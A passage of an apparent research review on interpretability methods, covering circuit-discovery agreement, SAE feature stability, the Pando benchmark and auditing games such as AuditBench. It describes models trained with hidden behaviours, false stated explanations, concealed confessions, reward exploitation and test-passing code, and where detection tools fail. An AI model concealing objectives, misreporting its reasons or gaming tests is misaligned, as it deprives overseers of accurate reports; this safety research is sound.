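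Mahale also checked whether the circuits get the same sentences right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong in 60% of cases. Cohen's kappa compares this kind of figure with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sentences by chance, so that level of observed agreement would give a kappa of 0. The kappa for the IOI circuits was close to 0, at 0.0146.

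Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of the circuits hardly perform the task. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, while the full model scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time. An accuracy of 51% is about what random guessing between the two names would give, and two circuits that perform at that level by guessing would have a kappa near zero regardless of their mechanisms.

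This may be partly because of how circuits entered the comparison. Just over half of the surviving combinations used a metric called comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. Only 13 of the 3,960 combinations using it were rejected, whereas most of those using each of the other three metrics were. Removing a few vital connections can do a lot of damage even if those connections can't do the task alone. A careful auditor would presumably notice that such a circuit doesn't work and not submit it, so the flip rate between careful auditors could be lower. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but had not yet done so.

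### Different circuits with a common core

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the same analysis to different inputs. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output D. They filled each sequence with words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixed control set. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

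Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from two samples of the same band. The average overlap between bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and the overlap within a band was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. The differences between bands are therefore little evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

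In the more direct test, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one condition, added them to the connections shared by all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly in their own condition. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own condition and by 73 points in the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the connections' own condition.

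In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were nearly sufficient, closing at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared core (the connections found in all five) and the whole circuit. The fully shared core was too small to work alone in the largest model, where it kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. We would expect this pattern if several routes work and ACDC selects slightly different ones each time.

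A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it could have found some. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablation showed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can thus detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

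Some of the other evidence is less persuasive. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But the circuits' average accuracies were between 86% and 96%, so they would agree on roughly 76% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. Swapping activations between frequency bands worked almost perfectly, but it worked best in late layers, where the swap may only transfer an answer the model has already computed.

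### Does agreement return at a coarser level?

Two circuits might share few connections but still use the same heads. In the copying task, the circuits largely shared the heads that matter most. The known mechanism combines heads that attend to the previous token with induction heads, and between 85% and 100% of it lay in the core that all conditions shared. The connections that varied came mostly from heads with no clear role in copying.

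Sheng and Fu show that agreement about heads can also be spurious. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The top ten heads in the two models' circuits had an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by position in the model's list of heads, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

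The agreement in their study was much coarser. They compared three training conditions by the share of the model's components in each condition's circuits, then repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. The order of the conditions stayed the same for all three kinds of circuit and both families of training data. Two random orderings of three items match one time in six, so a single match would be weak evidence, but six matches are harder to dismiss. However, circuits can keep the same order of size without containing the same components.

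Coarser descriptions of a circuit are not automatically more reliable. In the copying task, the coarser descriptions matched on the shared core and the roles of its heads. In the proof task, they clearly matched only on relative size. For IOI, Mahale's analyses gave different results even on whether the circuit was in early or late layers.

These results conflict less than they seem to because each study varied something different. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and compared circuits that nearly all worked well. Mahale varied the settings and included many circuits that did not work well. Sheng and Fu measured overlap between two separately trained models, which may have different mechanisms.

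Bayat Makou and colleagues think discovery methods draw from a set of interchangeable circuits, but Mahale thinks the low kappa rules this out for IOI. Kappa doesn't show who is right, because two circuits with the same core but different inessential connections could easily fail on different sentences. The agreement rates in the copying task are also compatible with a low kappa. A more informative test would take only the IOI circuits that perform well and check whether the connections most of them share are enough to do the task.

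### SAE features that do not recur

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem, since two SAEs can perform similarly but contain different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps and the other settings fixed.

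To compare features, they paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. On Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, the results were:

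| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 5 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data SAE, and with 25 million it was closer. Probing scores changed little with the amount of data. These scores alone would give no reason to suspect that most individual features were different.

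The "same partner" figures probably overstate the similarity. In one matched pair, the smaller SAE's latent responded to medical words, while the larger SAE's latent responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three examples Ghosh and colleagues describe, the partners have the same position in both SAEs' lists of latents, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Some latents may have been paired because of that shared start rather than because they had learned the same thing.

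The strict figures may make the smaller SAEs look worse than they are. Earlier researchers found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds also learn substantially different features. It is therefore fairer to compare the 28.9% with the share of features that two full-data SAEs with different seeds would have in common, which could be well below 100%.

The work on unstable features found that features that change between seeds can still span similar subspaces. These features also seem to contribute little to reconstruction. Similarly, in the copying circuits, a stable core accounted for most of the effect and the rest varied. Ghosh and colleagues sensibly recommend checking that a feature recurs before studying it individually.

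### What agreement can support

Agreement between analyses is evidence only against errors that they don't share. A circuit that recurs across seeds and prompts is probably not an accident of sampling, and if it also recurs across methods that work differently, it is probably not an artefact of one method. It may still be incomplete. In the A OR B network, every search that tests A first will return {B}, so any number of analyses could agree and all miss half of the mechanism.

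Disagreement weakens the claim that either circuit is *the* circuit for the task, though it doesn't show that either is useless. A claim about the part that recurs across analyses is easier to defend. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the extractions, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their study. Mahale suggests reporting what share of reasonable analyses lead to the most common claim, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

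Researchers could use models with planted mechanisms to measure how much confidence agreement deserves. They could check whether connections that several methods select are correct more often than those that only one selects, and whether agreement among three gradient methods is stronger evidence than the result of one. Averaging the scores of several methods did well in the MIB competition, but the judges measured faithfulness, and several different circuits can each be highly faithful.

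## Pando: predicting the decisions of models with planted rules

When several explanations do equally well on causal tests, a practical way to compare them is by how well each helps someone predict what the model will do next. Pando, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, does this with language models trained to follow hidden decision rules. An agent tries to predict a model's decisions using an interpretability tool, and Zhong and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of agents that never look inside the model.

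### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to work out that a model recommends only cars with poor fuel economy, while a second auditor, who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, doesn't work this out. The first auditor still didn't need the SAE if the model would have explained its rule when asked. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. To show that a tool adds something, researchers have to compare it with a black-box baseline that includes asking the model.

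The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested ways of extracting knowledge that models had been trained to hide. Tools based on the models' activations did better than a baseline that used only inputs and outputs. But prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, did better still without access to activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar problem with tools that describe activations in words. On some of the tasks used to test these tools, the describing model could do just as well from the input text alone.

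How well the model conceals its knowledge also matters. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if the knowledge is easy to elicit, a method's success shows only that the model concealed it poorly.

### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let $D$ be the examples of the model's decisions that the auditor has seen, $V$ the explanation the model gives when asked, and $W$ the tool's output. $X$ is a new input and $Y$ is the model's decision on it. Let $A_0$ be the best accuracy that any predictor could reach on new inputs from the examples and the explanation, and $A_W$ the best it could reach with the tool's output as well. The theorem puts limits on the difference:

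$$0 \le A_W - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output adds to the information about the decision already in the examples, the explanation and the new input. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't improve the best predictor.

The lower limit is zero because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the upper limit, suppose that without the tool, the best estimate of the probability that the model will say "yes" is 0.7. Guessing "yes" is then right 70% of the time. The tool can improve on this only by changing the estimate, and the gain in accuracy is at most the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the size of the change in terms of information.

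The limit is loose. A tool that removed all uncertainty would raise accuracy by 30 points, but the formula would allow a rise of about 55.

The theorem also concerns the best possible predictor, and real auditors may predict much less accurately. An auditor who reasons poorly about the examples could benefit from a tool that only points out what the examples already imply.

### 720 models with planted rules

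Pando has three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Each input has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five with whole numbers (such as price).

Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree, which is a series of tests leading to "yes" or "no". A tree of depth 1 tests one field, and a tree of depth 4 tests four fields one after another. In one policy example, the answer is "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

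Zhong and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on 100,000 examples of each rule. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The training examples used about 1,000 wordings, and the test used a new one. They kept only models that were at least 95% accurate.

They trained the models in three ways:

- With no explanation, a model learns only to answer "yes" or "no".
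- With true explanations, it also learns to name the fields and conditions behind its answer.
- With false explanations, it still gives the right answer but justifies it with a rule about entirely different fields. In the policy example, it would cite an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, which makes 720.

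For each model, every agent sees the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the model's answers. An agent may also receive the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 turns this information into a rule in plain English, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers. Since "yes" and "no" are about equally common, guessing would score about 50%.

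The rule is a planted behaviour, and nobody knows how the network carries it out. If the rule is to buy white cars with front-wheel drive, the network might check the colour first or the drivetrain first, or it might add up evidence from both and compare the total with a threshold. Even if an agent predicted every decision correctly, that would not show which of these the network does.

### Relevance patching

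The most successful tool is relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced as a more accurate version of attribution patching. Where attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, RelP multiplies it by a different coefficient, $\rho$:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[(n(x') - n(x))^\top \rho\big]$$

where $n(x)$ is a component's activation on the original input, $n(x')$ is its activation on the other input, and the average is over pairs of inputs.

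The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the components of each layer. It is designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer, which requires special rules for the non-linear parts of a transformer. For example, RelP treats attention weights as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Without the halving, RelP would count the product twice. If part of the network computes $x \times x$ and $x$ is 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18. Half the gradient gives the correct 9.

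On the IOI task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the effects of swapping the activations. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Like attribution patching, RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

Pando uses RelP to score inputs instead of components. It runs the modified backward pass from the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits to the input tokens, then adds up the token scores for each field. The plain gradient tool does the same with ordinary gradients.

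### From ten cars to a prediction

Zhong and colleagues print one case in full. In it, an improved agent, described below, combines RelP with other information. The model recommends cars by a depth-1 rule about fuel economy and was trained without explanations.

1. The agent sees ten cars. The model said "yes" to the four with 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon and "no" to the six with 35 or more.
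2. RelP gives fuel economy an average score of 20.7, followed by horsepower with 9.8 and year with 7.0. The average hides a large difference between the two answers. On the first car the model rejected, fuel economy scored 43.1, far ahead of any other field. On one that it accepted, fuel economy scored only 2.5, behind price, horsepower and year.
3. A short program looks for single-field rules that fit the examples. "At most 32 miles per gallon" fits all ten, and the next best rule fits eight.
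4. GPT-5.1 concludes that the model says "yes" if and only if fuel economy is at most 32.
5. GPT-4.1 applies this to new cars. A white 2019 Toyota with 560 horsepower gets 25 miles per gallon, so the prediction is "yes".

The agent was right about 97% of the held-out cars. Its few mistakes were presumably on cars close to the true threshold, which the examples narrow only to between 30 and 35.

The agent also receives the model's stated reasons, such as "no, because the mpg is 35", but these are weaker evidence than they appear. Whenever one field's score is more than 1.5 times the next highest, the agent includes that field in the opening words that the model must continue. In this example, the agent had probably supplied "because the mpg" itself.

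In one depth-3 case, GPT-5.1 did not make full use of a correct tool output. The rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and these had the three highest average scores. But GPT-5.1 had been told to start with a simple rule, and it settled on white cars with front-wheel drive, leaving out horsepower. It correctly predicted the model's decision for 75% of the held-out cars.

### Which tools helped

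The table shows held-out accuracy for each type of explanation, averaged over scenarios and depths. The last column shows the field F1 score on models trained without explanations. This score combines precision and recall for the fields that the agent's rule mentions, and a field counts as relevant if changing it alters the answer more than 1% of the time. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies of the language-model agents have 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

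| Information given to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Examples and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
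| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

The logit lens converts the residual stream at each layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Circuit tracing draws a graph of features leading from the input to the answer. Both tools and the SAE score within about two points of the examples alone, and circuit tracing is slightly worse in two of the three columns.

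The middle column clearly shows the elicitation confounder. RelP beats the examples alone by 6.4 points, its largest margin in the table. Without another baseline, this would look like RelP's best result, but asking the model does 2.4 points better than RelP. When the explanations are false, asking does worse than using the examples alone and 5.6 points worse than RelP.

The last row involves neither a language model nor any tool. A program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and lets the rest vote on each new input. This beats GPT-5.1 with the same examples by 2 to 3.5 points, so GPT-5.1 doesn't use all the information in the examples. When explanations are false, the vote is only 0.2 points behind RelP.

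The comparison favours the program because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, some of RelP's gain in accuracy could have come from better reasoning about the examples. Its field scores are stronger evidence that it adds information, since even the vote scores about 10 points lower on F1.

RelP's advantage over the examples alone varies with depth. On models trained without explanations, it is about 2 points at depth 1, where nearly every approach works, and about 6.5 points at depths 2 and 3. At depth 4, every agent scores between 57% and 61%. RelP's F1 at this depth is 57%, compared with 34% for the examples alone, but a depth-4 tree can contain 15 separate tests, and knowing some of the fields isn't enough to reconstruct them. The advantage is also larger with fewer examples, at about 10 points with three examples instead of ten.

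Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to build a better method. It tried 78 variants, including ones based on SAE features, attention weights and hidden states. The best variant, the agent in the car example, combined RelP with prefilling, candidate rules and a better prompt. It was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP alone, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

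### Why gradients help

To find out what the tools respond to, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each tool gives the five two-valued fields in the car scenario. They measured how much of the variation in these scores depends on which field is scored, on its value, and on whether it is part of the model's rule.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
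| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP gives a field a high score mainly when the decision depends on it. The logit lens scores some fields higher than others in every model, whatever its rule. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a difference between what the model represents and what it does. For example, a model's activations can encode a car's colour even if the model ignores colour when it decides.

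Pando also tests whether a field's score shows if that field is in the rule. This test doesn't depend on how well GPT-5.1 reads the output. The average AUROC over all ten fields (where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for plain gradients and about 0.5 for the SAE tools and the logit lens.

The results depend on how the researchers scored each output. For SAEs, they counted active features whose written descriptions mention the field. A feature that tracked the decision but had a vague description would get no credit. The features chosen by gradient rarely have descriptions that mention a car's fields, so they had little chance of scoring well. The results are therefore stronger evidence against SAE features with their published labels than against the features themselves.

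Gradients also have a natural advantage in this test. A field is in the rule if changing it changes the answer, and a gradient estimates how much a small change in the input would change the output. Methods designed to find where or how the network computes its answer don't have this advantage.

### Retraining the models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested how much Pando's results depend on how its models were trained. They took the rules of 80 car models trained without explanations and trained new models to follow those rules using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

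The original models had lost some of their general abilities. On a test of chat quality, they averaged 86% of the base model's score, and the new models did better. In one example, an original model gave no reason for its decision. This matters for the black-box baseline, since asking a model can fail simply because training has damaged its ability to answer.

The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. Four measures of how closely the new models resembled the base model explained 25% of the variation in how much the lens's accuracy changed. Wang, Bau and Wallace stress that this is only a correlation. For most of the other tools, they found no significant relationship.

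Pando also found that a rule's depth is a poor guide to its difficulty. Random trees often contain tests that make no difference because both outcomes lead to the same answer. Ten of the 20 depth-2 rules could each be reproduced on the test inputs with a single field.

Individual results are also unreliable, though averages over 240 models are much more stable. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran the same RelP agent five times on one depth-3 model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. It proposed a different kind of rule on almost every run and never found the right one.

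### Does failure here predict failure in real audits?

Zhong and colleagues present Pando as a favourable setting because the rules are short, the fields have names and the right answer is known. They argue that a tool that can't help here is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model, so the results put a lower bound on that problem's difficulty.

As with InterpBench, this holds only if Pando is easier in every way that matters to the tool. It may be harder for the SAEs, because they were trained on the original Gemma model and not on the fine-tuned ones. The rules are also arbitrary, so the original model was unlikely to have features for them. An SAE might more easily find a behaviour that a model learned during its main training. But when Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning data to preserve the original features, the SAE and logit lens tools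 still did only about as well as the examples alone, which counts against this explanation for the SAEs' results.

Pando is also harder than a real audit because its inputs are fixed. An auditor who could choose the inputs might take one car, change only its fuel economy and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this for every field would reveal much of what RelP reveals, without any access to the model's internals. Claude Code proposed something like this during its search, and the researchers told it that the rules didn't allow new inputs. The restriction makes the comparison between tools fair, but it also excludes the most obvious black-box alternative to RelP. RelP's lead of 4.7 points therefore applies to auditors who can't run their own experiments.

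In a later blog post, *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the researchers recommends using the benchmark as a sanity check and trusting its negative results more than its positive ones. This is sensible if a negative result means only that a tool hasn't yet been shown to be good enough to use in an audit. Concluding that the tool would fail in an audit goes too far, especially since the largest model in the main tests has only 2 billion parameters.

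As the post points out, the positive results may not carry over to hidden objectives. Every field in Pando corresponds to particular words in the input, so a method that scores words can easily score fields, but a hidden objective might not correspond to any particular words. It is also unclear whether tools that help with fine-tuned models help with behaviours that nobody planted. In August 2026, Anthropic found that none of the tools it tried on such behaviours beat a baseline given only the transcript.

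## Models trained to have hidden behaviours

An agent in Pando knows in advance that the model follows a rule and that the rule depends on some of ten named fields. Someone checking a new chatbot for unwanted habits has no such list. Auditing games resemble that situation more closely. One team trains a model to have a hidden habit, and an investigator who doesn't know the habit tries to identify it. A tool scores well if investigators succeed more often with it than without it.

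In one auditing game from 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it. But human investigators are expensive, and they can't audit the same model again once they know its objective. More recent games use AI agents, which can repeat an audit any number of times.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 for such games, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular context. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback when the user works at Anthropic.

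Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In transcript training, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about researchers who observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. These documents only describe the behaviour, but the model adopts it when told that it is PRISM-4.

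Many of these models described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would make the game too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used one model to extract these confessions and another to rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. Half of the 56 models were trained to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were also trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), using the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The models trained with KTO confessed least.

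The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model and may also have one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any is right. Each tool gets 16 runs on each target model.

Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the target model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.

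| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools did best, although none of them examines the model's internals. This seems to be mainly because the agent used the plain versions poorly. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding takes these decisions away from the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as agents improve.

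Text completion also suits the half of the models that were trained on documents. Its scaffolded version succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% on those with KTO. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models are equal in size, so the average on the transcript-trained models was only about 31%. A document-trained model was trained on thousands of texts about its own habit, so asking it to continue raw text is a good way to elicit one. A model that picked up a habit by accident would usually have no such texts to reproduce.

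The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on the matching transcript-trained models, and were 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone on the KTO models. No tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which combined transcripts with KTO.

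This comparison is somewhat unfair to the white-box tools. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools returned a fixed analysis of 50 prompts, while the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint and run them again. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why the white-box tools helped only on models with that training.

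### From evidence to a correct guess

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model writes code that passes a few known test cases instead of solving the problem. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this behaviour.

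A tool can also distract the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Tools helped much more in other cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one document-trained model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. SAEs raised this to 8, because features about governance and regulation prompted the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15.

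An auditing game therefore measures a tool and its user together. That is appropriate for finding out what helps in an audit, but a tool can score low even when its output contains useful information.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

White-box tools had done much better in earlier tests, possibly because the usual way of making a model organism leaves unusually clear traces inside it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All had been narrowly fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on data about a single subject.

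Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of text that have nothing to do with the habit.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the samples.
3. Convert the average difference into tokens, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes.

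Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent could also ask the models five questions, and it got the general subject right (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the results managed this for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results received a grade of 4 or more for only 30% of the model organisms, and the agent without them for only 1%, so the traces revealed the topic much more reliably than the details. The agent without the results did very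 well on models that play a guessing game about a secret word, because their answers openly reveal the game. This is another example of the elicitation confounder.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting: if every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always being slightly prepared for cakes. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference $\delta$ and put the original model's back:

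$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along $\delta$. The swap made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them also became better at predicting general text, as one would expect if a constant bias towards text about cakes makes predictions on other text worse. In the third, almost any swap of this kind hurt performance somewhat, so the result is unclear.

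Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces, and when the mixture had equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, the agents no longer averaged above 2. But in some models the mixture also weakened the false beliefs that the fine-tuning was supposed to plant, so the traces might be weaker only because the model learned the behaviour less strongly.

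### Seven ways to plant the same habit

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for the strength of the habit in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in any military discussion. They used two models with about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

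Six of their seven training methods are post-hoc, meaning they add the habit to a finished model. These use transcripts, documents or preference training (DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble how a real model might acquire a habit. OLMo's developers had published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could return to an earlier version of the model and rerun its original DPO stage with less than 2.5% of the examples changed or added.

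Of the 61 models, 42 cover every combination of three habits, seven methods and two base models. The other 19 are repeats with the data in another order or from another source. A further 96 models are distilled, meaning that a fresh copy of one base model learns to imitate answers from a model that has the habit and was built on the other base model.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. In the OLMo models in the main comparison, the habit appeared in 23% to 31% of answers for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. The match is loosest for Italian food, since even an untrained OLMo shows the habit in 3% of answers.

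They then tried four tools, all applied to the difference in activations between the trained model and its predecessor. For the activation oracles, an investigator who didn't know the habit read the oracle's descriptions and guessed. The average accuracy was:

| How the model got its habit | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a transcript-trained model | 28.9% |
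| Distilled from a document-trained model | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a post-hoc DPO model | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated DPO model | 4.8% |

In a control test, judges accepted at most about 6% of guesses by accident, so the oracles found almost nothing in models distilled from DPO models.

For the logit lens, a judge who knew the habit added up the probability of all related words among the top 100 tokens. The scores for submarines in OLMo's last layer show how much the training method can matter:

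| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The first model mentions submarines slightly more often than the last, but its score is a twentieth as high. The third tool, the Jacobian lens, is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. The two lenses are identical by design in the last layer, so they have the same spread there.

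The fourth tool, steering, adds the difference to the model's activations, and an investigator compares the resulting text with the model's normal output. For both steering and oracles, the integrated model was the hardest or second hardest to read for almost every habit and base model. The logit lens was an exception. With it, the integrated model had the highest score for Italian food, but that score was 0.024, in a layer where Szablewski and colleagues consider the scores no better than noise. The other training methods had no consistent order.

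Mixing in unrelated data was less effective than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This may be because Szablewski and colleagues compensated for the dilution by adjusting the training until the habit was equally common, whereas in Minder and colleagues' experiment the habit itself could get weaker.

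Narrow training doesn't seem to fully explain why traces are readable. The distilled models were also trained on transcripts, half of them with no unrelated data, yet many were very hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary post-hoc data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, whereas a distilled model learns from answers in another model's normal style. If so, a tool that scores well on post-hoc models may partly be detecting the style of the training data.

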